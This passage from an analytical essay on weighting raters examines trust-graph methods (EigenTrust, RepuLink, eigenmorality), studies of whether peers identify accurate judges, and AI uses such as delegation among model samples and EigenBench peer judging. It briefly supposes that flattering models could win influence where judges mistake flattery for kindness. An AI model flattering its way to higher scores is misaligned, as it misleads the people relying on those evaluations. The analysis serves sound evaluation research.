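A system can also compute separate scores for each rater, with all restarts at that rater, which avoids choosing seeds for everyone. The scores with restarts at A are then A's own view of the group. D and E together hold 32% of the total score when restarts are at C, and 56% when they are at B. B's scores are distorted most because B mistakenly trusted D, but the others' scores are distorted too because they trust B, directly or through A.

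Walter and colleagues propose a measure of this kind. A rater's trust in someone combines direct trust with the trust of the people they rely on, and each further step counts for less:

$$\tilde T = S+\beta S^2+\beta^2S^3+\dots$$

$S$ is the normalised matrix of direct trust, and $\beta$ is a discount of around 0.8. Without the discount and the direct term, each person would get the same trust score from everyone in a well-connected network. Some earlier methods removed all cycles before computing indirect trust. Walter and colleagues object that this deletes the links between a person's friends, so the method can't distinguish a close-knit group from a loose one.

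Personal scores take more computing, because a network of 10,000 people has 100 million pairs. Walter and colleagues reduce the work by scoring only a selection of people for each user. A more basic problem for training AI is that a developer who fits one reward model needs one weight per rater, and so has to decide whose view to use. Averaging the five personal lists gives D and E 65%, because their own lists count too. The average of everyone's personal scores equals PageRank with restarts spread evenly over all accounts, so fake accounts regain their influence.

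Personal scores are more useful when people can reasonably get different results, as with film recommendations. Prost cites research by Massa and Avesani on the review site Epinions, where many users were trusted by some and distrusted by others. Massa and Avesani describe the choice between global and personal scores as a trade-off between tyranny of the majority and echo chambers.

### Limits on how much trust can flow

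Even with restarts, a ring gains weight because the same trust circulates inside it many times. Advogato, a website for free-software developers, avoided this by treating trust as a flow from a seed through links of limited capacity. Suppose A can send two units to B, and each accepted account uses up one. B uses one unit and passes the other to D, which uses it and has nothing left for E or any other account that D invents. The number of bad accounts accepted is therefore limited by how much capacity honest people pass to them.

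Honest newcomers face the same limit. If D were a nurse who knew ten other good nurses, and none of them knew anyone else in the group, the system would shut out all ten. The system also produces a list of accepted accounts, which doesn't show how much better one rater is than another.

SybilGuard and SybilRank, two systems for finding fake accounts, use random walks but rely on a similar bottleneck. They assume that honest people are well connected to one another and have few links to fake accounts, so a short walk from an honest seed rarely reaches the fakes. The assumption fails if many honest people accept endorsements from strangers or endorse strangers in return. Prost also cites work by Schoenebeck and colleagues showing that such methods fail against attacks at the edge of a network, where honest people have few connections.

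### Penalties for bad endorsements

So far, B has lost only some influence to the ring by endorsing D. Some systems make endorsers share the consequences of how the people they endorse behave. Werthenbach and Pouwelse describe an invitation-only system from 2011 in which a member's reputation is a weighted average of their own record and the average record of the people they invited. If the invitees' average counts for a quarter, a member with a record of 0.9 whose invitees average 0.3 has a reputation of 0.75.

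Wu and Konstantinidis (2026), in *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation*, extend this to whole chains of endorsements. Their system, RepuLink, keeps endorsements separate from feedback on how people behaved. Complaints about someone create a penalty signal, which rises towards 1 as they accumulate. If $E$ is the matrix of endorsements and $s$ lists the signals, the penalties for endorsers are

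$$\pi=\gamma Es+\gamma^2E^2s+\gamma^3E^3s+\dots$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount below 1. With a discount of one half, someone whose only endorsement went to a person with a signal of 1 gets a penalty of 0.5, and someone who endorsed only that endorser gets 0.25. Rewards for endorsing people who do well travel back in the same way.

In a simulation, two people received positive feedback equally often, but one had endorsed a well-behaved person and the other a badly behaved one. Their reputations diverged to 0.87 and 0.60, respectively. Wu and Konstantinidis also tested RepuLink and EigenTrust on ratings that 5,881 Bitcoin traders gave one another. RepuLink ranked a trader from a high-reputation group above one from a low-reputation group about 83% of the time, compared with 75% for EigenTrust.

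The figure was 81% for the full system with endorsements, but Wu and Konstantinidis defined the two groups by the traders' ratings and number of endorsements. The test therefore shows how well the scores agree with other information from the same network, not whether high-scoring traders were honest. The penalties alone hardly changed most traders' ranks, and the rewards caused most of the reordering.

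Penalties require evidence that someone judged badly. If nobody checks the ground truth, the only evidence is other people's opinions, and RepuLink's formula gives every complaint the same weight, whoever makes it. An attacker could use fake accounts to complain about an honest rater and damage everyone who endorsed that rater. Similarly, in Prost's simulations of a reputation system for scientists, reviewers' criticisms were rarely settled because evidence was seldom available. Penalties may also discourage people from endorsing newcomers, because endorsers would share the penalty for newcomers' mistakes.

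Prost's own defence tracks several signals and judges each account by its weakest, so raising a single signal gains nothing. In simulations on synthetic data, rings and networks of fake identities lost rank once their efforts grew beyond a small scale. But honest accounts' ranks also matched their quality less closely, because one weak signal can lower the rank of an account that is strong on all the others.

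### What a ranking of endorsed people can satisfy

Attackers aside, Tennenholtz (2004), in *Reputation Systems*, shows that three reasonable requirements for ranking people by endorsements can't all hold:

- **Generality:** the rule gives a ranking for every possible pattern of endorsements.
- **Transitivity:** if one person's endorsers are more important than another's, that person ranks higher. Endorsers are more important if they can be matched one-to-one with the other person's endorsers so that each ranks at least as high, with a strictly higher rank or an endorser left over somewhere.
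- **Weak monotonicity:** if someone ranks higher without having more important endorsers in this sense, at least one of their endorsers must outrank one of the other person's.

The proof needs only four people. P endorses Q, Q endorses R, R endorses P, and S endorses P. S has no endorsers, so S must rank last. If R ranked equal to or above P, applying transitivity around the circle of P, Q and R would lead to a contradiction, so P ranks above R. Q must then either tie with P or rank between P and R. If Q ties with P, Q outranks R even though Q's only endorser, P, ties with R's only endorser, Q. If Q ranks between P and R, P outranks Q even though P's endorsers, R and S, both rank below Q's only endorser, P. Either way, the ranking breaks weak monotonicity.

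PageRank with an even 15% restart gives P a score of 0.333, Q 0.320, R 0.310 and S 0.038. It counts S's small endorsement as an advantage for P, which seems reasonable but breaks weak monotonicity. In other networks it can also break transitivity, because an important person who endorses twenty people gives each of them a twentieth of their own score, which may be less than a minor figure gives by endorsing one person.

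Tennenholtz proves that a rule can satisfy any two of the requirements. The rule that gives up weak monotonicity ranks people by their number of endorsers, then uses the endorsers' own ranks to break ties. This rule would be a poor choice in an open system, because anyone could move up by creating accounts to endorse themselves.

### The majority that approves of itself

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had the idea of applying the calculation to morality while a student in the 1990s. In his 2014 essay *Eigenmorality*, he proposes that a moral person is someone who cooperates with other moral people and refuses to cooperate with immoral ones. This definition is as circular as PageRank's, and Aaronson resolves it the same way. Everyone starts with equal credit and earns more by cooperating with people who have credit, until the amounts settle.

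Tyler Singer-Clark, a student of Aaronson's, tried this on computer programs playing a repeated game in which each player can cooperate or cheat. One version gave no credit for cheating anybody, and the program that always cooperated came first. The other version rewarded players for cheating cheaters. In that version, a program that retaliated only after being cheated twice came first, and the program that always cooperated scored below the median. The program that always cheated came last in both. The results fit most people's intuitions fairly well, but the two versions rest on different assumptions about whether it is good to punish wrongdoers, and the calculation can't show which is right. Aaronson accepts that choosing between such measures is itself a moral judgment.

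Aaronson also gives a case where both versions fail badly. Suppose 98 people are always kind to one another and cruel to two others, who are kind to each other and cruel to the 98. In the first version, each member of the majority earns credit from 97 people and each outcast from one, so after two rounds the majority's scores are 9,409 times as high. In the second version, the outcasts' scores are negative. The two groups differ only in size, so a majority whose members admire one another can, in effect, define itself as good.

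The theorist Luca Trevisan added that the measure can't distinguish a crime syndicate, which people hate for its crimes, from an ethnic minority of the same size that they hate for being different. Aaronson suggests recording who started each conflict and what people knew at the time, so that only unprovoked cruelty counts against someone. The matrix of who is kind to whom doesn't contain this information.

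In EigenTrust, by contrast, everyone has one unit of trust to give, so the two outcasts pass their scores to each other and keep 1% each if restarts are spread evenly. If all the seeds belong to the majority, the outcasts' scores fall to zero. The outcasts endorse only each other, as D and E did, so seeds that suppress a ring of fake accounts also suppress an isolated minority. Two raters who know that a common medical belief is wrong could be in the same position if most other raters share the belief and endorse people who agree with them.

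Aaronson is more hopeful about using such scores to find experts, an idea the essay calls "eigendemocracy". The scores can let a few experts outweigh a majority who are wrong, but only if people in that majority recognise who understands the subject and endorse them. Researchers have since tried similar ideas on AI, including EigenBench, in which AI models judge one another, and the moral graph, which records which values people consider wiser than others.

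Rahul, a reader of the essay, raised what Aaronson considers the biggest problem with eigendemocracy. People had reasons to link to web pages before Google ranked them, so the links contained real information. If trust statements serve only to decide votes, people can choose the outcome they want and then claim to trust whichever experts support it. Raters who knew that their endorsements set one another's weights would be tempted to do the same. A company might learn more by looking at whom raters ask for help when they are unsure.

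EigenKarma, a project by volunteers in the AI alignment community, took the upvotes that users already gave to posts for other reasons and turned them into a network of trust. It used this network to score every author from each reader's point of view, so a million upvotes from strangers would not affect what a reader saw. But someone who opened a new account and upvoted one person could see roughly whom that person trusted. Newcomers without upvotes also had trouble getting noticed. A few communities tested EigenKarma in early 2023, but the volunteers have since largely abandoned it.

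## Whether well-regarded judges judge better

Delegation and trust scores both depend on people recognising who judges well. In Berinsky and colleagues' quiz groups, the correlation between competence and delegations received was only 0.17. Other researchers have tested this more directly by having people rate one another and comparing the ratings with measured performance.

### Experts rated by their peers

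For *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 experts in fields such as public health, biosecurity and ecology. Participants briefly introduced themselves, then privately rated themselves and everyone else from 0 to 10 on how well they expected each person to do on test questions. Next they estimated five to ten quantities from their own field whose true values the organisers knew. After seeing and discussing one another's estimates, they answered again.

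People largely agreed about who the experts were. Self-ratings and the average ratings from others had a correlation of 0.85, and the agreement was strong even where most people knew each other only from a one-minute introduction. Those with more years of experience got higher ratings in every workshop. The table shows how well the ratings predicted accuracy. (Its signs are the reverse of those in the original, so a positive number means that better-regarded people were more accurate.)

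| Workshop | People compared | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, Melbourne | 21 | 0.39 | −0.12 |
| Biosecurity, Christchurch | 24 | −0.22 | 0.01 |
| Frog ecology | 13 | −0.19 | 0.47 |
| Public health | 25 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Risk analysis | 20 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant, and Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to identify the accurate people is to test them, which seems a little too strong. In a group of 20, a correlation must exceed about 0.44 to be significant, so a single workshop could detect only a strong link. Nine of the twelve correlations are positive, and the average of all twelve, weighted by group size, is 0.18 in both rounds, almost the same as in the quiz groups. Luck also plays a large part in a test of ten questions or fewer, so the true link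 is probably somewhat stronger.

Even so, following the best-regarded person would have been a poor policy. In five of the six workshops, the group's average estimate was about as accurate as that person's, or more so. (The comparison seems to favour the group, because its average was taken after the discussion and the individual's answers before it.) The workshop results fit the theory in *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014), which shows that, for numerical estimates, a weighted average of several judges almost always beats picking the single best one, unless the group can identify the best judge with certainty.

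### Recommendations and credentials

One study, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, comes close to testing nomination itself. Of the 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef, 18 took part because another participant had recommended them. Their accuracy did not clearly differ from that of people recruited through advertisements, conferences or professional networks, but with so few of them, the study could easily have missed a modest advantage.

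Credentials don't reliably identify good judges either. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, participants predicted whether published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the work. Their accuracy had no detectable relationship to their education, publications or experience. It was moderately related to their scores on a numeracy test and to their own ratings of their statistical expertise. More accurate participants were also more likely to point out that a claim lay outside their field.

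Specialists may even do worse on their own subject, which is where a system that delegates by topic would send them questions. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* compares forecasts about cancer studies according to whether the organisers had identified the forecaster as an expert on that study's subject. The average Brier score, a measure of squared error where lower is better, was 0.61 for forecasts on the experts' own subjects and 0.52 for the rest. That difference could be due to chance, but the specialists were clearly more optimistic about their own area, giving a probability of at least 75% in 63% of forecasts, against 51% elsewhere.

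Training seems to help in some tasks. In *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, clinicians with a relevant formal qualification were right 85% of the time, and qualification and confidence both predicted accuracy. Years of work experience did not, although the workshop participants seemed to rate one another by experience.

### Weighting experts by their test results

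Weak links between standing and accuracy could mean that experts are about equally accurate, leaving peers no difference to recognise. The best evidence against this comes from a method that the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s for risk studies on subjects such as nuclear safety and volcanic eruptions. The method ignores reputation and weights experts by how they do on about ten calibration questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn.

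Experts give a range and a middle value for each quantity. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes how the method scores the experts. The statistical accuracy score measures how plausible the true values are if the expert's stated probabilities are right. An expert who gives 90% ranges should miss about one true value in ten. If seven out of ten fall outside the ranges, the probability of so many misses is roughly 1 in 110,000, and the expert scores close to zero. A second score, informativeness, rewards narrow ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if statistical accuracy falls below a cutoff.

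*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports on 530 experts in 49 studies. About three-quarters of the experts stated probabilities that a standard statistical test would reject as a poor fit to the true values.

They also checked whether the differences between experts were just luck. For each question, they shuffled the answers among a panel's members, which creates imaginary experts with no lasting differences in skill. They did this 1,000 times per panel. If skill didn't matter, the real panel's average statistical accuracy would be in the top 5% of the shuffled results in two or three of the 49 studies, but it was in the top 5% in 20. Experts therefore differ in ways that persist from question to question, although Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck alone may explain the differences in about a fifth of panels.

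Researchers disagree more about whether performance weights improve a group's forecasts. These weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies when researchers set and tested them on the same questions, but testing this way makes any fitted method look better than it is. A fairer test is to set the weights on 80% of the calibration questions and test them on the rest. On this test, Colson and Cooke found that performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies, and the later paper reports 42 of 49.

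Robert Clemen, who first asked how the method does on new questions, left out one question at a time and found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach on 40 studies and found no significant difference. Colson and Cooke reply that this approach is biased against performance weights. In their example, one expert gives a coin an 80% probability of heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both experts deserve equal weight, and the combined forecast is 50%. If we leave out one tail, the first expert looks four times as good as the second, so the combined forecast for the missing tail drops to 32%. If we leave out a head instead, the forecast for that head also drops to 32%.

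The objection is sound but doesn't settle the matter. Cooke invented the method and is an author of both favourable papers, and the tests score forecasts with the same measure used to set the weights, accuracy multiplied by informativeness. On statistical accuracy alone, equal weights did slightly better on new questions, averaging 0.54 against 0.43 for performance weights. Performance weights had the higher combined score because their ranges were narrower. Someone who mainly wants to avoid a misleading range might reasonably prefer equal weights.

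Weights based on ten questions are also unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, eight experts received some weight in at least one of the 560 ways of choosing the training questions. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from 0 to 100% depending on which questions were chosen. If a developer weighted raters by a short test, influence could become about as concentrated as it does when many people choose the same delegate.

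Forecasting tournaments can use much longer records. Colson and Cooke cite Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which won a five-year tournament run by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. The project selected a small group of "superforecasters" from more than 3,000 ordinary citizens, based on their results. This is good evidence for choosing forecasters by track record, but it doesn't show whether their peers could have named the same people.

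### Neighbours who knew one another's businesses

The strongest evidence for peer judgment comes from Amravati, India. *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* (Hussam, Rigol and Roth, 2022) studied 1,345 people who ran very small businesses, such as tailors, grocers and hairdressers. The researchers put neighbours into groups of about five and asked them to rank the group's members by how much a grant of 6,000 rupees, about $100, would increase each person's monthly profits. They then gave the grant to a randomly chosen third of the entrepreneurs. Because the choice was random, comparing the later profits of winners and losers at each rank shows how much the grant helped people at that rank.

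On average, the grant raised monthly profits by 9.4% of its value. For people whose neighbours had placed them in the top third, the gain was 24% to 30%, or about 1,400 to 1,800 rupees a month. For the bottom third, Hussam and colleagues couldn't rule out that the grant had no effect. Giving the money to the top-ranked people would have roughly tripled the return.

Masetto and Ubfal (2023), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reproduced the main findings and found a coding error in one table. The corrected table makes the neighbours' advantage look smaller. For profits, the top third picked by a prediction from survey answers such as education, income and business size had a return of 25.8% a month, against 24.2% for the top third picked by the neighbours' rankings. Combining the two raised the return to 37.8%. So the neighbours knew something that the survey missed, but someone limited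 to one source would do better with the survey.

The average of several opinions was much more informative than one. In the online appendix, a one-point higher rating from a single neighbour, on a five-point scale, predicted about 91 rupees more in monthly gains from the grant. A one-point higher average from four neighbours predicted 673 rupees more. Part of that gap is arithmetic, since the four ratings must rise by a total of four points to raise their average by one. The gap still matters for the choice between mechanisms, because a delegation relies on one person's opinion of another, while a trust score can combine many opinions.

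Other studies of nomination have had mixed results. In an earlier version of their paper, Hussam and colleagues describe an experiment in Kolkata in which good workers referred other good workers if the employer gave them an incentive. In South Africa, borrowers were no better than the lender at picking reliable borrowers among their peers. Villagers in Indonesia were worse than a standard formula at identifying households with low consumption, but better at identifying those who considered themselves poor.

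### What happened when money was at stake

The neighbours ranked one another's expected returns before anyone had mentioned that rankings could affect the grants. The researchers then told half the groups that whoever the group ranked highest on the next few questions would get extra tickets in the grant lottery. These questions were about income, profits and assets, so the researchers could compare the answers with what people had reported about themselves in an earlier survey.

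The rankings' correlation with the truth was 30% to 34% lower in these groups. People favoured themselves, their relatives and their close friends. The prize was only a somewhat better chance of winning $100, and participants didn't know how many extra tickets were on offer. Raters would have a much stronger reason to distort their nominations if those nominations decided who kept a well-paid job.

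Hussam and colleagues tried two remedies:

- **Paying for truthfulness.** Some groups received payments from a peer-prediction formula, which compares each person's report with those of others. The researchers told them that people who reported what they truly believed would earn an extra 100 rupees on average, about two-thirds of a day's wage. Reports about other people became substantially more accurate and favoured family and friends less. Reports about oneself hardly improved.
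- **Reporting in public.** In other groups, people knew that their neighbours would see their rankings. This made reports about others more accurate when nothing was at stake, but had no effect when the rankings influenced the lottery.

The researchers didn't explain the payment formula to participants, so the result shows only that people respond to a credible promise of payment for honesty. The formula might not keep people honest if they knew how it works.

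### How much a weak signal is worth

The Indian and Australian results are more similar than they look. When neighbours ranked one another's household assets, a household ranked one percentile higher was, on average, 0.22 percentiles higher in actual assets, which is roughly comparable to a correlation of 0.22. A link that weak can still be valuable to someone giving grants to hundreds of people, because errors about individuals average out, but it is much less useful for choosing one person to answer for everybody.

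Suppose 21 raters err independently and have an average competence of 65%, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. Suppose also that the correlation between standing and true competence is 0.4, about twice what the studies measured, to allow for noise in their short tests. If competence and standing both follow a bell curve, the best-regarded rater will be right about 71% of the time. The most competent will be right about 80% of the time, but peers usually won't pick that person. A plain majority vote of all 21 will be right about 92% of the time.

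Standing could still justify a small adjustment to a rater's weight. Under the same assumptions, a rater whose standing is one standard deviation above average has an expected competence of 68%, compared with 62% for a rater one standard deviation below. Log-odds weights would then give the first rater about 1.6 times the weight of the second, which is a smaller difference than the doubling produced by a single delegated vote.

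Even a fairly short direct test is more informative about a judge's competence than peer standing. Assuming the same spread of competence, scores on seven test questions would be about as informative as peer standing, and scores on 50 would correlate with competence at nearly 0.8. When a developer has questions with known answers, nominations can add at most a little to a test.

### When nominations carry information

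In Amravati, people reported visiting another member of their group 22 times in the previous month. They could see whose shop was busy and who had wasted money, and they had nothing to gain from the ranking of returns. The workshop experts mostly had to rely on one another's qualifications and years of experience. Some of them knew one another professionally, but this didn't make the ratings noticeably better, perhaps because colleagues rarely see one another's estimates checked against the truth. These contrasts suggest nominations are most informative when nominators see the work, learn how it turned out and gain nothing from their choice. No study has varied all three conditions, so this is partly a guess about why the results differ.

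Raters of AI outputs usually work separately and don't see one another's judgments. A developer could easily change this by showing raters a sample of their colleagues' past judgments, with reasons. Discussion might also improve judgments directly, since average accuracy rose after it in all six workshops. But raters who see one another's work may copy it, which would make their errors less independent.

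Learning the results is harder, since nobody may ever find out which of two explanations of a difficult subject misled its readers less. Without results, raters are likely to nominate colleagues who agree with them, which would reward popular errors. When results are known, the developer can score raters directly. Nominations are therefore most useful for questions that nobody can check but that resemble ones where raters have seen each other proved right or wrong. Even then, someone has to find out whether skill on the checkable questions carries over to the others.

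Developers have the most control over what nominators gain. They can keep nominations secret, ignore those between friends, and avoid basing anyone's pay or job on them. But if nominations determine weight, developers cannot remove the temptation to nominate people for their views, which Aaronson's reader Rahul described. Test questions avoid this problem, and experts may object to them less than one might expect. Only one of the 124 people who attended the workshops refused to let the researchers use their estimates.

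## Delegation and trust graphs applied to AI

In the nomination studies, people judged other people. Researchers have also used delegation and trust scores to combine or rank the outputs of AI models. In two of the three projects below, the judges are language models. In the third, people say which of two values is wiser, so the graph links values rather than raters. The projects test parts of the method on AI, but no human rater nominates another in any of them.

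### Delegation among samples of one model

A language model's output is partly random, so it may answer the same question differently each time. Developers often ask many times and take the most common answer. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, replaced this vote with delegation. They had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answer each of the 12,032 multiple-choice questions in the MMLU-Pro test 128 times, writing out its reasoning each time. They divided each question's 128 responses into 16 groups of eight and treated each group as one voter, whose answer was the most common one in the group.

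Each group keeps part of its vote for its own answer and delegates the rest. The share it keeps depends on the entropy of its eight answers, a measure of how spread out they are:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{-\sum_\ell p_\ell\log p_\ell+\frac{K-1}{16}}{\log 8}$$

Here $p_\ell$ is the share of the eight samples that gave answer $\ell$, and $K$ is the number of different answers. The term with $K$ corrects for the small sample.

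| How the eight samples split | Share of its vote the group keeps |
|---|---|
| All agree | 100% |
| 7 and 1 | 79% |
| 5 and 3 | 65% |
| 4, 2, 1 and 1 | 33% |
| 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 | 16% |

The rest goes to groups with similar reasoning. A second model turns each written explanation into a list of 4,096 numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Explanations of the same question all score between 0.88 and 0.99 out of 1 for similarity, so Sakai and colleagues first subtract the average for the question to leave only their differences. Each group then delegates to the others in proportion to their similarity and gives nothing to groups whose similarity is negative. Without the subtraction, delegation did no better than majority vote. The votes circulate until they have all reached an answer, as in the fractional delegation described earlier.

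### When a minority can win

On one philosophy question, ten groups chose a wrong answer and six chose the right one. The ten kept 29% of their votes on average and sent 53% of the rest to the six. The six kept 33% and sent 48% of the rest to the ten.

So for every vote that the ten finally kept, about 0.71/0.29 × 0.53 = 1.33 votes crossed to the other side. For the six, the figure was about 0.99. If $W$ is the final number of votes for the wrong answer, then the right answer gets $16-W$, and

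$$W = 10-1.33\,W+0.99\,(16-W)$$

The solution is about 7.8 votes for the wrong answer and 8.2 for the right one, so the minority wins. The full calculation, with separate figures for each group, gives 7.1 and 8.9. The six groups used similar reasoning, with an average similarity of 0.52. The ten used unrelated reasoning, with an average of 0.05, and their reasoning was closer to that of the six than to one another's.

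The same reasoning gives a general condition. Suppose $k$ groups favour one answer and a smaller number $m$ favour another, with $n=k+m$. Let $c_A$ be the number of votes that leave the majority's side for each one it keeps, and $c_B$ the same for the minority. The minority wins if and only if

$$n\,(c_A-c_B)>k-m$$

In the example, the left side is about 5.4 and the right side is 4. If the six had sent a little over 52% of their delegated votes to the ten instead of 48%, the majority would have won.

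No pattern of similarity can overturn a majority of twelve groups to four if the twelve are confident enough to keep at least two-thirds of their votes on average. This guarantee is compatible with the impossibility theorem of Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia because it holds only above a certain level of confidence. The condition treats all groups on one side as identical, but it still predicted the winner on 96.5% of the questions where fewer than twelve groups agreed.

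The condition doesn't depend on which answer is correct. On an engineering question, seven groups chose the right answer and seven chose a wrong one. The model was more consistent in its mistake, so the wrong answer won. A common misconception could also produce many similar explanations, and delegation by similarity would then send votes towards it.

### How much delegation adds

Sakai and colleagues tried several rules for how much of its vote a group keeps, always delegating the rest by similarity:

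| Rule | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of the 16 groups | 40.7% |
| Keep more if the samples disagree and their reasoning varies | 41.7% |
| Keep more if the reasoning varies | 41.9% |
| Keep more if the samples agree | 42.2% |
| Best possible choice among the groups' answers | 44.7% |

The best rule correctly answered 366 questions that majority vote got wrong, and missed 185 that majority vote got right. Chance is very unlikely to explain this difference.

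They also tried giving more votes to better peers, using four measures of quality. None improved on similarity alone, and 11 of the 25 combinations they tested did significantly worse. They attribute this to weak groups passing on much of what they receive, which tends to move votes towards better groups without any extra rule. They conclude that the entire gain comes from deciding when to delegate.

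The second half of that conclusion follows from their tests, but the first half is doubtful, because entropy seems to matter much less than they suggest. The third rule in the table achieved about four-fifths of the gain while keeping almost the same share of every group's vote, between 48% and 52% in the philosophy example. Even the second rule, which gives more weight to groups whose samples disagree, achieved two-thirds of the gain.

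Part of delegation's gain over majority vote may come from counting every tied vote as wrong, since delegation nearly always produces a winner. If the right answer was one of two tied leaders on about 360 questions (3% of the total), breaking those ties with a coin toss would have added as many correct answers to majority vote as delegation did.

Grouping the samples also discards information. Suppose nine groups split five to three for A over B, and the other seven choose B unanimously. A wins nine groups to seven, although 83 of the 128 samples chose B. A majority vote of all 128 samples would avoid this problem and produce fewer ties, but they don't include it in their comparison.

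Another missing comparison is a vote in which each group casts the share it keeps and discards the rest, which is the partial abstention that Strnad favours. In the philosophy example, the majority would have stayed ahead by 2.9 votes to 2.0, so delegation did more than reduce the weight of uncertain groups. One example doesn't show which method is better overall.

The evidence that consistency indicates accuracy is also weaker than it looks, because it combines easy and hard questions. The most consistent quarter of groups were right 59% of the time, compared with 35% for all groups. But most groups will be both consistent and right on an easy question, which doesn't help to choose between groups that disagree about a hard one. The model's own estimates of whether its answers were true were slightly worse than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

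On more than half the questions, no group had the right answer, so no method of choosing between the groups could have found it. All 128 samples come from the same model and share its gaps in knowledge. Human raters may know different things, so a rater could delegate to someone who knows more about a question. But choosing delegates by how similar their reasoning is would be risky, because raters would mostly pass their votes to people who share their assumptions.

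### Models that judge one another

Multiple-choice questions have correct answers, but developers also want to measure qualities such as kindness, on which reasonable judges disagree. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) has language models judge one another and combines their judgments with EigenTrust. Its inputs are the models, a written list of criteria called a constitution, and a collection of scenarios, mostly questions from Reddit.

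Two models answer a scenario without being shown the criteria. A judge model, which isn't told which model wrote which answer, reads the constitution and comments on each answer separately. It then picks the better one or declares a tie. The judge compares each pair in both orders, because some models tend to favour whichever answer comes first. If the two verdicts contradict each other, the comparison counts as a tie.

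Chang and colleagues fit a version of the Bradley-Terry model to these comparisons. Unlike the standard reward model, it accounts for which judge made each comparison, so it allows for two judges interpreting the same constitution differently. They use the fitted model to compute a trust matrix, whose entries estimate how often each judge would pick each model's answer as the best of all. They then use EigenTrust to turn the matrix into scores.

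Suppose one model judges all the answers to a scenario, and the model that wrote the best answer judges the next scenario. A model's score can be interpreted as the share of the time it would serve as judge. The reported ratings convert these shares to a scale on which 1500 means an equal share.

With about 30,000 comparisons over 1,000 scenarios, Chang and colleagues ranked eight models on each of three constitutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first for kindness, Grok 4 for conservatism and Kimi K2 for deep ecology, a philosophy that values nature for its own sake. Models' ratings of themselves were a poor guide to their rankings. Grok 4 gave itself full marks for kindness but came sixth, while Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest marks and came third. The work was presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, and the newer version also ranks 37 models.

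Some evidence suggests that the scores measure what they should. A small Llama model scored 1426 on a constitution about being loving, the lowest of six models. A copy that other researchers had trained on that constitution scored 1573, and a copy with the constitution in its instructions scored 1579.

Instructions had a large effect in another test too. Chang and colleagues combined five models with five personas, such as "empathetic" and "corporate", and had all 25 combinations judge one another on kindness. They attribute 79% of the variance in scores to the persona and 21% to the underlying model. Their calculation counts all variation within a model as the persona's effect, so the 79% also includes differences in how much a persona changed each model. The split also depends on the choice of personas, and five similar ones would have increased the models' share.

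### Whether better-behaved models judge better

Giving high-scoring models more influence makes sense only if models that follow a constitution more closely are also better at judging whether others follow it. Chang and colleagues state this as a key premise and acknowledge that it may not always hold. They write that kind models are probably better at recognising kindness, but plainspoken models may not be better at recognising plain speech.

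Even kindness is an uncertain case, because a model that developers trained to write warm answers can still fail to notice when another model's warmth is insincere. If most models mistake flattery for kindness, models that flatter will score highly and gain more influence over what counts as kind. Aaronson found the same problem with majorities that approve of themselves.

The premise had little effect on the kindness ranking, because the weights were nearly equal. Converted back to shares, the ratings give Gemini 2.5 Pro about 17% of the weight and last-place Llama 4 Maverick about 9%. The effective number of judges is 7.6 out of eight. A simple average of the judges' opinions might have produced much the same ranking, but the paper doesn't report one.

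Chang and colleagues also tested the method on questions with known answers. They had 15 models answer GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. Judges chose between two models' answers without seeing the answer key. The resulting ranking put 12 of the 105 pairs of models in the wrong order, judged by the models' actual accuracy. A random ranking would get more than 50 pairs wrong on average.

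Models with little scientific knowledge can therefore still help identify those with more. But 11 of the 12 errors were among the 36 pairs formed by the nine most accurate models. The method separated weak models from strong ones but was much less reliable at ordering the strong ones. For example, it ranked Kimi K2, the third most accurate model, eighth.

The weights were again almost equal. GPT 3.5 Turbo, which answers 31% of the questions correctly, had about two-thirds the weight of Grok 3 Mini, which answers 84% correctly. So this test shows that the models' combined opinions contain useful information, but it doesn't show that trust scores combine them better than equal votes would. The premise is also easier to accept here than for kindness, because choosing between two answers to a science question requires much the same knowledge as answering it.

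Seven people, including some of the researchers, also judged the kindness of the eight models' answers. For each person and each model, the researchers computed how that judge would divide one unit of trust. They measured the distance between two judges by adding up the differences in how they divided it. The average distance was 0.313, both between two people and between a person and a model.

The figure for two people includes each person's distance from themselves, which is zero. Without those zeros it rises to about 0.37, so people agreed slightly more with the models than with one another. Part of this may be noise, since each person judged only about 50 scenarios. Results from seven people, some of whom designed the method, also can't show whether the models judge kindness as the wider public would.

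### Who joins and what they favour

The scores depend on which models take part. In a group of four, Grok 4 scored 1501 for kindness and GPT 4.1 scored 1482. After Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku joined, Grok 4 fell to 1478 and GPT 4.1 rose to 1487, putting GPT 4.1 ahead. Claude 4 Sonnet also scored 13 points higher when Claude 3.5 Haiku took part than when it didn't.

These changes are small. Some ratings on the conservatism constitution varied by a similar amount when different models wrote the text, with a standard deviation of up to 16 points. Still, the changes raise the question of whether a company could improve its model's rank by entering more of its own models.

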